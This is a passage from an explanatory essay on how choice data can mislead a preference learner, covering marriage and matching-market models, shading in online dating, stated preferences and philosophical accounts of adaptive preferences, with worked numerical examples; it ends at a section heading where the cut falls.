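Take the simplest case, with one type of man and one type of woman. Let a be a man's average gain from marrying before any transfer, g a woman's average gain, and t the transfer. Individual tastes vary around these averages according to the Gumbel distribution, so the noisy-choice formula applies to each side, with β equal to 1:

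ln(couples / single men) = a − t

ln(couples / single women) = g + t

The transfer adjusts until as many men as women want to marry. Adding the two equations removes it:

ln[couples² / (single men × single women)] = a + g

To measure the joint gain, we can therefore square the number of matches and divide by the product of the numbers left unmatched on each side. Suppose this ratio is always 4. The joint gain is then its natural log, ln 4, or about 1.39.

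| | 100 men, 100 women | 100 men, 60 women |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 67 | 49 |
| Share of women who marry | 67% | 81% |
| Share of men who marry | 67% | 49% |
| Women's gain after the transfer | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| Men's gain after the transfer | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| Joint gain | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The second column comes from solving N² = 4 × (100 − N) × (60 − N), where N is the number of couples. The equation has another solution, 165, but there are not enough people to form that many couples. *Unique equilibria and substitution effects in a stochastic model* (2010) proves that the model also has only one feasible outcome when there are many types of men and women.

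Tastes are identical in the two markets, but women are scarcer in the second, so men there must offer 0.75 more to marry. A preference learner that treated marriage as each person's free choice would wrongly infer that women in the second market want marriage twice as much as women in the first, and that men in the second, unlike those in the first, prefer being single.

The counts show the joint gain and what each side gets after the transfer, but not how much of the joint gain comes from each side's own preferences. In the first market, the data fit perfectly if men value marriage at 1.39, women value it at 0, and men transfer 0.69 to women. They fit just as well if the roles are reversed.

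Researchers also need to count single people, because records of couples alone cannot show how much people value marriage (Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié, 2026, *The Econometrics of Matching with Transferable Utility*). Those records can still show which types are drawn to each other, such as whether two graduates gain more from marrying each other than from marrying non-graduates.

Choo and Siow applied the model to the United States in the 1970s. Between 1970 and 1980, the number of unmarried men in their data rose by 46 percent and the number of unmarried women by 39 percent, but marriages rose by only 6.5 percent. In the model, doubling the number of people of every type doubles the number of marriages, so population growth should have produced far more marriages. After accounting for age, Choo and Siow found that the gain from marriage had fallen substantially for young adults. They estimate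 that the legalisation of abortion in some states explains up to 20 percent of that fall. The model measures the gain from marriage relative to staying single, so legal abortion may have reduced it by making single life more attractive, even if young people liked their potential partners as much as before.

### What the marriage model takes for granted

The model assumes that people can find each other without effort and that everyone has the same information. It also assumes that a man cares about the type of woman he marries but not about which woman of that type. Under this last assumption, 1,000 graduate couples could swap partners at random and everyone would be as happy as before. Chiappori and colleagues simulated markets in which that assumption is false. Estimates of which types gain most from pairing up were still surprisingly accurate, although the errors mattered more when the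 two sides were very unequal.

The assumption about how individual tastes vary is harder to check. Researchers can find joint gains that exactly reproduce the counts from a single market under any distribution of tastes they choose, so a perfect fit is no evidence that they chose the right distribution. *Partial Identification in Matching Models for the Marriage Market* (2019) examines what researchers can learn about the joint gain when they assume less about these tastes.

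### Markets without transfers

In some markets, people cannot attract a partner by offering better terms. American hospitals set trainee doctors' salaries before the residency match begins, and dating site users don't pay each other for replies. Who matches with whom therefore depends on how each side ranks the other.

Different preferences can produce the same couples. Suppose there are two men and two women, and that one man and one woman are graduates. If everyone prefers a graduate, the two graduates pair off and the other two settle for each other. If everyone prefers a partner with the same education, the same couples form. A learner given only the couples cannot infer whether the non-graduates got the partners they wanted.

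Records of who approached whom can help reveal tastes, because non-graduates who prefer graduates will approach them first. *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) estimated tastes from the first messages that users of a dating site sent, then used deferred acceptance to predict who would pair up. The predictions largely reproduced how closely partners on the site resembled each other in age, looks, income, education and ethnicity, but only when they included a taste for similar partners. The predictions for marriages understated how similar real couples are in education, possibly because people meet many of their partners at school or work, which is a constraint and not a taste.

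In theory, a tiny imbalance in numbers can greatly affect whom people match with. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,001 women each rank everyone on the other side in a random order. In a stable matching, the average man gets his seventh choice and the average woman her 145th. With 999 women, the positions reverse. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, showed that this effect disappears when people rank only a few potential partners. In a market of this size, it appears only when lists contain roughly 48 names or more. With 25 names each, both sides get about their fifth choice. The researchers also examined high school admissions in a large American city, with nearly 75,000 applicants for 73,000 places. Adding or removing up to 20,000 applicants changed the results only gradually.

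### Employers who hire several people

When each person has one partner, researchers can learn little from match data about either side separately. Diamond and Agarwal (2017), in *Latent indices in assortative matching models*, proved that researchers can learn much more when each employer hires at least two people, provided all employers rank workers alike and all workers rank employers alike.

Suppose the most skilled doctors go to the best training programmes. Researchers observe only the prestige of each doctor's medical school and the size of each hospital, not skill or programme quality. If prestige has a correlation of 0.9 with skill, and size has a correlation of 0.4 with quality, then prestige and size have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, assuming that the remaining variation is random. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.4 gives the same result, so if each programme takes only one doctor,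 researchers can't tell which case is true.

When each programme has two doctors, researchers can compare colleagues, who have similar skill because a programme that could attract a better doctor would not keep a much weaker one. The correlation between the prestige of colleagues' medical schools is therefore 0.9² = 0.81 in the first case and 0.4² = 0.16 in the second. Once researchers know that prestige has a correlation of 0.9 with skill, they can divide 0.36 by 0.9 to get the 0.4 for hospital size.

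In *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match*, Agarwal (2015) used this idea to study American family medicine, where about 430 programmes take on some 3,000 new doctors a year. He let doctors differ in what they want from a programme but assumed that all programmes rank doctors in the same order. To learn how doctors' tastes differ, he used characteristics that matter to only one side. For example, if doctors like to work near their birthplace but programmes don't care where doctors were born, a link between birthplace and workplace reflects what the doctors want.

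This inference relies heavily on the assumption that employers agree about what makes a good candidate. If one hospital values research and another values bedside manner, their doctors may differ for reasons unrelated to overall skill, so comparing colleagues becomes less informative.

Agarwal's estimates also help explain why these doctors accept low pay. They earned about $47,000 a year, some $40,000 less than physician assistants. A lawsuit had blamed the centralised match for preventing them from bargaining. Agarwal found that they value good training so much, and places at good programmes are so limited, that even if they could bargain freely, their average pay would be at least $23,000 below the value of their work. Someone who saw only the salaries might think the doctors cared little about money, when they were in effect paying for training.

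### Whether people avoid likely rejection

People looking for a partner may also shade their choices toward those more likely to accept, depending on how much effort and worry it takes to approach someone. Suppose a man values a date with Alice at 10 and a date with Beth at 6. He has a 5 percent chance with Alice and a 20 percent chance with Beth, so a message to Alice is worth 0.5 on average and a message to Beth 1.2. If the effort and worry of sending each message amount to 0.1 on the same scale, he writes to both. If they amount to 0.6, he writes only to Beth, and an observer may wrongly conclude that he prefers her.

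Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *What Makes You Click?*, tested for this behaviour among 3,702 men and 2,783 women who used a dating site in Boston and San Diego in 2003. The site recorded every profile a user viewed and whether the user then sent a message, so the researchers knew what each person was choosing from. Men wrote to 12.5 percent of the women whose profiles they viewed, and women to 9 percent of the men. The researchers measured looks by paying students to rate users' photographs.

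*What Makes You Click*, an early draft, reports that users were more likely to approach attractive people whatever their own rating. If fear of rejection had shaped these choices, less attractive users should have avoided the most attractive people. The researchers also developed a way to correct for such avoidance, called shading, by letting the decision to write depend on the chance of a reply. The published paper used two tests and found no evidence that shading played an important role.

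This result may depend on how easy and low-risk it was to send a message. Subscribers were anonymous, could write to as many people as they liked, and could reuse the same text. Rejection was also routine, since 71 percent of men's first messages and 56 percent of women's received no reply. Asking out a colleague carries more risk. Even online, the evidence is mixed. In a dating game that paired players according to how they ranked one another, players with higher popularity ratings received worse rankings during the game but more messages after it. This suggests that some players liked the popular users but ranked them lower for fear of rejection.

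The tests on the dating site do not rule out another kind of strategic behaviour. Hitsch and colleagues assume that a user writes to anyone who exceeds a minimum standard, and in theory this standard depends on the market. If women become scarce, each woman can expect better offers and will reject men she would once have accepted. Her standard changes because of what she expects others to do, so her behaviour is strategic shading even if she never avoids a man for fear of rejection.

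A learner can allow for this by comparing each person's choices with her other choices. Suppose the log odds that she writes to a man equal his utility to her minus her standard. With a standard of 3, she writes to a man worth 2 to her 27 percent of the time and to a man worth 1 to her 12 percent of the time. If her standard falls to 2, the rates rise to 50 and 27 percent, but the difference in log odds between the two men is still 1. Hitsch and colleagues did this by estimating a separate standard for each user. A learner that compared raw message rates across users would mistake a high standard for a lack of interest.

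Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, studied users of a free dating site in four large American cities. They argue that measuring desirability requires data on unanswered messages as well as answered ones, because data on couples cover only whom people ended up with. They ranked users by messages received and found that both men and women, on average, pursued partners about 25 percent more desirable than themselves. Replies became much less likely as the gap widened. Even so, 21 percent of those who aimed higher got a reply from someone "out of their league", according to the University of Michigan ISR summary *Bruch finds online daters contact prospects more desirable than themselves*.

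Scientific American reports the interpretation that daters are "optimistic realists", who aim high but take their own position into account. This can seem to conflict with the evidence against shading. But the average gap in desirability between senders and recipients cannot show realism on its own, because it would also appear if everybody ignored their own position. Suppose desirability runs evenly from 0 to 100 and people receive messages in proportion to it, whoever the sender is. The average sender would be at 50 and the average recipient at 67. To detect realism, researchers have to check whether less desirable senders choose less desirable recipients. Even if they do, the cause could be a taste for similar partners. If shading were widespread, the most attractive people would receive fewer messages, so a ranking based on messages would understate how much others wanted them.

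### What people say they want in a partner

Asking people directly does not reliably avoid these problems, because their answers often fail to predict whom they like. On the site that Hitsch and colleagues studied, men's stated preferences about a partner's race matched their choices, but women's did not. Most speed-dating studies have also found little connection between the traits people say they value and the people they find attractive.

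*Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy* (Zhao, Sidari and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,145 speed daters, far more than most earlier studies, and found evidence that stated preferences matched what people found attractive for four of nine traits. It then simulated daters who acted on their stated preferences, and the connection between preference and attraction for any single trait was still very weak on average. If nine independent traits matter equally, each accounts for only a ninth of the differences in attraction. A woman who values humour may still turn down a funny man because of the other eight traits. Weak results for one trait are therefore poor evidence that people misreport what they want or do not know it.

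Zhao and colleagues tried four ways of combining all the traits into one score. Each showed an apparent connection, but further checks suggested that the scores themselves had produced these connections.

Stated preferences are also hard to interpret, because someone may be saying how important a trait is or how much of it an ideal partner would have. If a man's ideal is a moderately outgoing partner, he will turn down both very shy and very outgoing women. A learner that assumes more of a trait is always better or always worse may conclude that he doesn't care about it. In *What is a Mate Preference?*, Conroy-Beam, Walter and Duarte compared several models on two samples of American couples and found that ideal levels explained the pairings better than importance weights did.

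However, data from couples may be misleading. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that people lower their stated standards when a partner falls short of them. If someone's partner closely matches their ideal, they may have found what they wanted, or they may have adjusted their ideal to fit the partner.

### Learning one's own preferences while competing

Employers find out how good a worker is by hiring her, and workers find out whether they like a job by doing it. The discussion so far has assumed that people already know what they want. Machine-learning researchers study this kind of learning as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and learns only about the ones she tries. Competition makes the problem harder because a learner may not get the option she wants to try.

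Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, give an example that works with three employers and three workers. The bakery would do best with Ali, the café with Bea and the restaurant with Cam. Each employer reports a ranking based on optimistic estimates, which give little-tried workers the benefit of the doubt, and a platform assigns workers by deferred acceptance. Suppose the restaurant wrongly ranks Ali above Cam:

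1. The restaurant makes Ali an offer, and he prefers it to the bakery's.
2. The bakery turns to Bea, who prefers it to the café.
3. The café turns to Ali, who prefers it to the restaurant.
4. The restaurant hires Cam.

The restaurant gets its best worker despite its mistake, while the bakery and the café get their second choices. The same thing happens in every later round, so the restaurant never employs Ali and never discovers that he is worse for it than Cam. An observer who learned from the restaurant's rankings would repeat its mistake, and more rounds would not correct it.

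Competition also makes it harder to learn what the other side prefers. *Learning Strategies in Decentralized Matching Markets under Uncertain Preferences* (Dai and Jordan, 2020) studies colleges that use past decisions to predict which students will accept an offer. A student's answer depends on which other colleges admit her. If a popular rival expands, more students will turn a college down even though they like it as much as before. The college must therefore account for changes in competition before it attributes a fall in acceptances to a change in students' preferences.

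Payments can remove some of these obstacles. Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, show that without costs or transfers, a platform cannot guarantee both stable matches and good long-run outcomes for everyone. With suitable costs and transfers, it can guarantee both and also fairly share the losses from learning. The result assumes that the platform can set these payments and that participants report their current estimates.

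Many careers have no such platform. Cen and Shah give the example of people from a group that universities repeatedly turn away, who may never learn enough about academic work to decide whether they want it. If one of them does not apply for a research post, it may be because she never had the chance to form a preference, not because she is hiding or has given up a wish for an academic career.

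## Adaptive preferences: when the want itself changes

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox fails to reach some grapes and walks off saying that they are sour. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form because the alternatives are, or seem, unavailable. Unlike a fox who is only constrained or strategically shading his choices, a fox whose preferences have adapted no longer wants the grapes, so his behaviour matches his wants.

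The argument was against utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. *Sour grapes* points out that if someone bans the fox from eating the grapes, a utilitarian has to say that the fox loses nothing, because he thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he will never eat them, so his preferences can't easily justify the ban.

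Adaptation also makes prediction harder. The methods for auctions, school admissions and marriage markets assume that utility depends only on the person and the option, but under adaptation it also depends on the menu. Suppose the elite college is worth 2 to the student while it is open to her and 0 once she believes it is closed, and the local college is worth 1 throughout. If a researcher surveys her while the elite college is closed and records her current utilities perfectly, the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 predicts that she would pick it 27 percent of the time if it opened. But if her old want returned when the college opened, she would pick it 73 percent of the time.

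### Competing definitions

Philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences must form unconsciously, whether they must be bad for the person who has them, and whether that person's options must have been unjustly narrow.

Elster's definition requires only the first. The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the change happens below awareness, in reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of wanting something he cannot get. The change may leave him better off, since it spares him frustration, and nobody wronged him by putting the grapes out of reach.

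Ben Colburn also requires the process to be unconscious, because he sees adaptation as a covert influence, one that the person is necessarily unaware of. A student who realised that she had come to think less of the elite college only because it would reject her could hardly go on thinking less of it for that reason.

Amartya Sen came to the subject by studying how to measure poverty. People who have been poor for a long time may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so a survey of their satisfaction understates what they lack. This is a problem whether they lowered their hopes unconsciously or on purpose.

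In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum also addresses deprivation. She judges preferences against a list of what everyone should be able to do and be, which includes living free from violence. Her account covers people who never wanted something because they grew up without it, unlike the fox in Aesop's fable, who wanted the grapes first.

Serene Khader calls preferences "inappropriately adaptive" if they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions unfavourable to that flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions. Rosa Terlazzo also considers the options a person lacked, but argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for that person from one point in their life and bad from another, because adapting may change what benefits them.

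Donald Bruckner's definition is the broadest, covering any preference that a person shapes to fit her feasible options, including one she forms for the first time. He thinks many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and asks whether the person endorses them on reflection.

| Philosopher | Must the process be unconscious? | Must the result be bad for the person? | Must her options have been unjustly narrow? |
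|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Yes | No | No |
| Colburn | Yes | No, though it reduces her autonomy | No |
| Sen | No | It hides a deprivation | She must be deprived, whatever the cause |
| Nussbaum | No | Yes, judged against the list | Usually |
| Khader | No | Yes, it conflicts with basic flourishing | They must have been poor, whoever is to blame |
| Terlazzo | No | Not from every point in her life | They must not have been good enough |
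| Bruckner | No | No | No |

Suppose the student unknowingly stopped wanting the elite college because it seemed out of reach, and is now happy at a good local one. Elster, Colburn and Bruckner would all call her preference adaptive. Khader probably would not, because a good local college is compatible with basic flourishing. If the student had given up on education altogether, Khader's definition would be much more likely to apply.

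To predict what the student would choose if she had more options, a machine only has to determine whether her limited options caused her present want. The harm and the injustice matter to someone deciding how much that want should count.

### Resignation and false belief

A resigned person still wants the thing but has stopped pursuing it. If the student were resigned, she would accept a place at the elite college the day it was offered, but if her preferences had adapted, she would turn it down, at least at first.

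It can be hard to tell whether someone is resigned or has come to want something different. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She did not see it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Since she disliked the abuse all along, she seems closer to resignation than to the fox, but her view of what she was entitled to changed a great deal. A survey that asked only whether she accepted her situation would have missed her dislike of it.

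The fox may also have a false belief. If he thinks these grapes taste sour, a single taste would correct him, but if he has stopped liking sweet grapes, he is not mistaken about anything. Similarly, the student may wrongly believe that the elite college teaches badly. An adviser can test this by giving her the facts. If she then wants to go, her underlying tastes had not changed.

The test is less reliable when the belief is a response to the barrier. A student who needs a reason not to mind the barrier may accept that the teaching is good but then decide that the other students are snobs. If an adviser corrects one belief and the student's ranking doesn't change, the adviser should check whether the student has replaced that belief with another.

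### Learning from experience

People also change their minds for good reasons. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* distinguishes changes caused by learning something about the world from fundamental changes, which new information does not explain. If the student visits the elite college and finds that it does not teach the subject she loves, she ranks the college lower but still loves the subject. If she loses interest in the subject, the change may be fundamental. Some economists and philosophers doubt that fundamental changes happen, and would look for new information that explains her loss of interest.

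Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that a person may have no ranking of some options, so preference change includes forming a preference where there was none. The student may never have compared the two colleges. If so, the barrier may have stopped her from forming a preference, but it did not make her give one up.

People who have spent time with an option may prefer it because they have learned more about it or because they are used to it. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses Elster's question about a farmer who returns to the countryside after working in the city. He may have learned that country life suits him better, or he may be unable to give up his old habits. A student who comes to prefer the local college after two years there raises the same question. She now knows much more about it than about the elite college,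 and she has made friends and settled in.

### Deliberately changing one's own wants

Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend training oneself not to want what one cannot have. Elster calls this character planning and distinguishes it from adaptation because the person chooses it, acting on a preference about her own preferences. The student might decide that longing for the elite college is making her miserable, stop reading about it, and look for things to enjoy at the local one. If she succeeds, she will prefer the local college, as an adapted student does, but she will know how her preference changed.

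Elster suggests that adaptation typically makes people think less of what they cannot get, while character planning makes them think more of what they can. Mongin replies that this difference is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Suppose the elite college was worth 2 to the student and the local one 1. The local college ends up ahead by 1 whether adaptation lowers the elite college to 0 or character planning raises the local one to 3, so the student's choices between the two will look the same.

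A third option can help distinguish the two students if its value has not changed. Suppose that taking a job straight after school is worth 0 to each of them throughout. With β = 1, the adapted student picks the local college over the job 73 percent of the time, and the student who planned her character picks it 95 percent of the time. But the researcher has to assume that the job's value stayed the same, which is doubtful if giving up on the elite college also affected how the student felt about working.

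Elster also suggests that adaptation tends to overshoot, leaving people more hostile to the lost option than they need to be, while deliberate change does not. Mongin notes that nobody had tested this and that the two processes often mix. A soldier who asks to go to the front may hope that combat will make him braver, which is character planning. Once there, he may also become numb to danger without intending to.

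Deliberately limiting one's own options is different, because it doesn't immediately change what one wants. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, a student might miss the elite college's deadline on purpose so that she cannot be tempted to apply. Her want stays the same at first, but it may change after months without the option.

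### Reversals when the menu changes

Elster also proposed a test for adaptation. If a person's wants do not depend on what is available, making a third option available should not reverse her strict preference between two others. Suppose the student prefers the local college to the state university while the elite college is closed to her, but prefers the state university once the elite college becomes available. She may have lost interest in academic research when the elite college seemed out of reach, and so thought less of the state university too.

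This test misses many cases. If the student turns against the elite college alone, her ranking of the other two stays the same. The test also doesn't flag a strict preference that fades into indifference. And a reversal can happen without adaptation. As with the trips to Paris and London, adding an option can change how people compare the existing ones. People may also learn something from the new option. If the elite college sends a recruiter to her school, the student may learn what a research degree leads to and reconsider the state university.

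Mongin notes that Elster offered the test only tentatively, and that one of his own examples fails it. The example compares life before the Industrial Revolution, the industrial society that followed, and a fairer industrial society that people could imagine but not have. Elster suggests that people's wants became more autonomous over this period. The new wants look autonomous by one of his criteria, because people now wanted something better than anything available to them, unlike the fox, who is content with what he can get. But people also reversed their ranking of the first two societies, which makes the new wants look adaptive by his other criterion.

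The test also requires people to rank the same options before and after the change. Mongin objects that to do this, a villager before the Industrial Revolution would have needed to foresee industrial society. A researcher who asks a twelve-year-old for an early ranking of colleges faces a milder form of this problem, because the child may never have heard of them.

### Experiments on choosing and liking

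Psychologists have studied since 1956 whether choosing changes what people want. That year, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances such as toasters, choose one of two to keep, and then rate them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had first been rated similarly. Brehm attributed this widening gap, known as the spread of alternatives, to the discomfort of having turned down something good. Many later experiments found the same pattern.

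In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this design can produce a spread even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman gives a toaster and a coffee maker 5 points each, but ratings are imprecise, and her true liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Half the time she likes them equally. The other half, she likes one at 6 and the other at 4, and she chooses the one she likes better. Averaged over all the cases, her true liking is

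- chosen appliance: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5
- rejected appliance: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5

If her second ratings are right on average, they will differ by 1 point. Her liking for each has stayed the same, even though choosing seems to have moved the two apart. The choice revealed a difference that did not show up in the first ratings. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi later showed that the general proof needs stronger assumptions than Chen and Risen had stated, so stable preferences do not always produce a spread. The design is still flawed, because stable preferences can produce one.

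One solution is to add a group that rates everything twice before choosing. The choice cannot have influenced either rating, so any spread in this group comes from the way the researchers sorted the items. If the spread is 1.4 points among people who chose between the two ratings and 1.0 among people who chose after both, only the 0.4-point difference is evidence that choosing changed preferences.

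Another solution is to set up a choice that people's existing tastes cannot guide. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too quickly to read, but the screen showed no destinations. Afterwards, they still gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen, but not to places a computer had chosen.

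A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies with designs that avoid the problem. On average, choosing widened the gap by about 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. So choosing does seem to change preferences, but by less than the classic design suggests.

An effect of this size could reverse the student's ranking if she liked the two colleges almost equally, but probably not if she strongly preferred one. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, illustrate this with a comedy sketch in which heretics must choose between cake and death. No psychological trick would persuade people to prefer death, but most choices are less clear-cut, so preferences can shift more easily.

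### Devaluing a goal after failure

The free-choice experiments differ from the fable because participants could have had either item. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent came closer to the fable in 2020 with six experiments on about 1,300 people. In the basic design, people took a practice test and were randomly given good or bad feedback. Those given bad feedback predicted that doing very well later would make them less happy than those given good feedback did. Because the feedback was random, the difference can't be explained by people who care less about a test doing worse on it.

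People who were told they had failed and then received a top score were happier than they had predicted. This suggests that failing changed their prediction of how success would feel more than it changed how success felt. Similarly, the fox would call the grapes sour but enjoy them if he got them.

If the student resembles these participants, she sincerely ranks the local college first because she underestimates how much she would enjoy the elite one. Her ranking has adapted without any change in what she enjoys. An offer alone might not reveal this, since she would decline it because of the same mistaken forecast. She would have to spend at least some time at the elite college. The experiments lasted minutes, though, and someone who has gone without an option for years may also have lost the ability to enjoy it.

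### New York families who changed their rankings

High school admissions in New York show how hard it is to tell learning from adaptation outside the laboratory. Narita (2015), in *Match or Mismatch*, studied 91,289 families who applied for the 2004–05 school year. They ranked up to 12 schools in November and December, and the city assigned places by deferred acceptance. In April and May, families could reapply by listing up to three schools they now preferred to their assigned school. Those whose request failed kept their assigned place. About 7 percent of families reapplied. Of these, 71 percent asked for a school they had originally ranked below their assigned school or left off the list.

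Narita argues that most of these reversals reflect real changes in what families wanted. About 80 percent of the families who reversed their rankings had not used all 12 spaces in the first round. If they had always preferred the new school, they could have ranked it above the assigned one at no risk, because deferred acceptance is strategyproof.

*Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching* (2023) points out that this argument assumes families reported their preferences truthfully. Many applicants elsewhere leave out a favourite school because they expect it to reject them. If a New York family did this in December and then heard in March that a neighbour's child had got in, the family might ask for the school in April even though its preferences had not changed.

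The prospect of a second stage can also change how families rank schools in the first stage. *School Choice with Appeals* studies systems in which the original list affects which rejections a family can challenge later. In England, about one in five appeals succeeds, so families have reason to think about appeals when they make their lists. New York's process was different, but deferred acceptance guarantees that honest ranking is safe only within a single round, so the guarantee did not cover a family that expected to reapply.

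Even if the changes are real, they are mostly the opposite of sour grapes. An adapted family would come to like its assigned school and think less of the schools it had missed, but the families who reversed their rankings turned against their assigned school. Elster calls this counteradaptive preference, as when the grass looks greener on the other side of the fence.

Learning is another explanation, and Narita offers evidence for it. Most families who reapplied said they had learned something new about the schools or their own preferences. Some had not realised how far away the assigned school was, or how unpleasant the journey would be. Fewer than 5 percent said they had moved house, and fewer than 5 percent said they had made a mistake on the first form. The schools they now listed were on average more than 20 percent closer to home than those on their original lists, and no worse academically.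 Families gave their reasons to the officials who would decide on their new applications, so they may have shaped those reasons to improve their chances. Narita thinks this is unlikely to have exaggerated the role of information, because moving house or making a mistake would have sounded like a better excuse.

The 71 percent figure comes from the families least likely to show adaptation. A family that had come to love its assigned school had no reason to reapply, so its change of preference isn't counted among the reversals. To learn about the other 93 percent, Narita used the lotteries that partly decided who got which school. Only 2.5 percent of the families who got their first choice reapplied. If reapplying took no effort and families felt no attachment to their assigned school, this would mean that hardly any families had changed their favourite, and nearly every family with a lower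 choice should have reapplied. But averaged across the 11 lower ranks, about 86 percent did not. Something other than satisfaction with their original ranking, such as the effort of reapplying or attachment to the assigned school, must have kept them there.

It could have been the trouble of reapplying or a new liking for the assigned school. Narita separates them by looking at the new lists. The effort of filling in the form might stop a family from reapplying, but once it has decided to do so, that effort no longer affects which schools it prefers. About 40 percent of the families who reapplied named fewer than three schools, which implies that they liked the assigned school better than all those they left out. In the model, a family's utility from a school after the first round is

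new utility = U(school) + γ, if it is the assigned school
new utility = U(school), otherwise

where U includes whatever the family has learned about schools in general and γ is the extra change for the assigned school. The estimates show that γ is often positive, so families tend to become fonder of the school they got.

Adaptation would produce a positive γ, but so would learning, if families found out more about their assigned school and liked what they found. Narita allows for both explanations, along with habit, and the data do not separate them. A preference learner that used the first lists would miss the changes. One that used the later preferences would be more up to date, but could not tell whether a family had learned that its school was good or had come to accept a disappointing one.

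### Data that could separate the distortions

The simplest way to distinguish adaptation from constraint and shading is to ask people to rank options when the ranking has no consequences. A researcher can ask the student which college she would choose if every college were free and certain to admit her. She can put the elite college first if only cost or competition holds her back, but she will still put the local one first if she has adapted. The answers should be private, because a student who has just lost out may claim not to care to save face. She also needs to know what the colleges are like, or the survey will miss options she never noticed.

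Removing the barrier shows what people do as well as what they say, but it does not always explain their choices. The Michigan students who still did not apply after the mailing may have preferred another college, adapted their preferences to the options they thought they had, or doubted the offer. Following students over time can help distinguish the first two explanations.

| Explanation | Ranking without consequences | First response to an offer | Ranking after time with wider options |
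|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference for the local college | Local first | Declines | Local first |
| Constraint she knows about | Elite first | Accepts | Elite first |
| Strategic shading | Elite first | Accepts | Elite first |
| Adaptation | Local first | Declines | Elite may come first again |

The table assumes that students with a constraint or a reason to shade want the elite college, and that nobody learns anything new about either college. To separate constraint from shading, a researcher can change only what the student believes about her rivals. This will affect her application only if she is shading.

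Learning is harder to rule out, because a student who spends time at the elite college will find out more about it. To separate learning from adaptation, a researcher could randomly assign students to three groups. The first gets nothing, the second gets detailed information about the college, and the third gets the same information and a guaranteed place. Suppose 20, 30 and 45 percent of these groups, respectively, later rank the college first when the ranking has no consequences. Information then raises the share by 10 points, and the guaranteed place raises it by another 15, as we would expect if preferences adapt to what is available. Some of those 15 points may still come from learning, because students have more reason to read about a college they can attend.

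Admission lotteries allow a test in the other direction. Suppose that students with equal priority all rate a college before the draw, giving it 8 out of 10 on average, and rate it again a week later, before anyone has started there. If the losers' average falls to 7 and the winners' stays at 8, losing has lowered the college's appeal. Chance decided who lost, so the gap does not come from the problem Chen and Risen identified, in which a choice reveals an existing difference in taste. The ratings from before the draw show that the gap arose because the losers lowered their ratings, not because the winners raised theirs. A third rating a year later would show whether the change lasted.

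None of these methods works well for someone who adapted so early that she never wanted the alternative. She has no earlier ranking to compare with her present one, and her tastes may no longer respond when the barrier is removed. Researchers can compare her with similar people who grew up with the option, preferably where access was random. That comparison can show that the barrier changed what people in her position tend to want, but not whether she herself would have wanted something else.

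## Whether wants adjusted to scarcity should count

Suppose an adviser knows the whole history of the student's want. She used to prefer the elite college, she lost interest because it seemed closed to her, and she now sincerely prefers the local one. The adviser still has to decide what to recommend. Many philosophers think her present want should count for less because of how she came to have it. Their argument has three steps:

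1. She has the want because the alternatives were closed to her.
2. A want with that origin has no authority over what is good for her.
3. So satisfying it does not show that she is well served.

If this conclusion is true, it means only that her contentment is not enough to show that the local college is right for her. It may still be the right choice, and the adviser has no licence to push her towards the elite one.

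Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which is too broad as it stands. People often give up childhood career ambitions because they could not have achieved them. As Begon notes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, we do not usually doubt their commitment to their adult occupations for that reason. Defenders of the argument have to explain which unavailable options give us reason to discount a want, and why.

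### The cases behind the argument

Much of the argument's appeal comes from cases of long deprivation. Sen's examples are beggars without hope, dominated housewives and people hardened by unemployment, who suppress their suffering to survive. A government that measured welfare by satisfied desires would conclude that these people were doing tolerably well. It would also have little reason to spend money on them, because they ask for so little.

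Nussbaum's best-known example is Jayamma, an Indian woman who hauled bricks at a kiln for very low wages. The kiln paid women less than men, even though the women's work was heavier, and denied them promotion. Jayamma did not protest or get upset about things she could not change. Nussbaum concluded that Jayamma seemed to lack any sense of being wronged, or of having rights that someone could violate.

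Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Khader concludes that if development aims to satisfy people's preferences, governments must satisfy even the preferences that bad circumstances have deformed.

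### Three grounds for discounting the want

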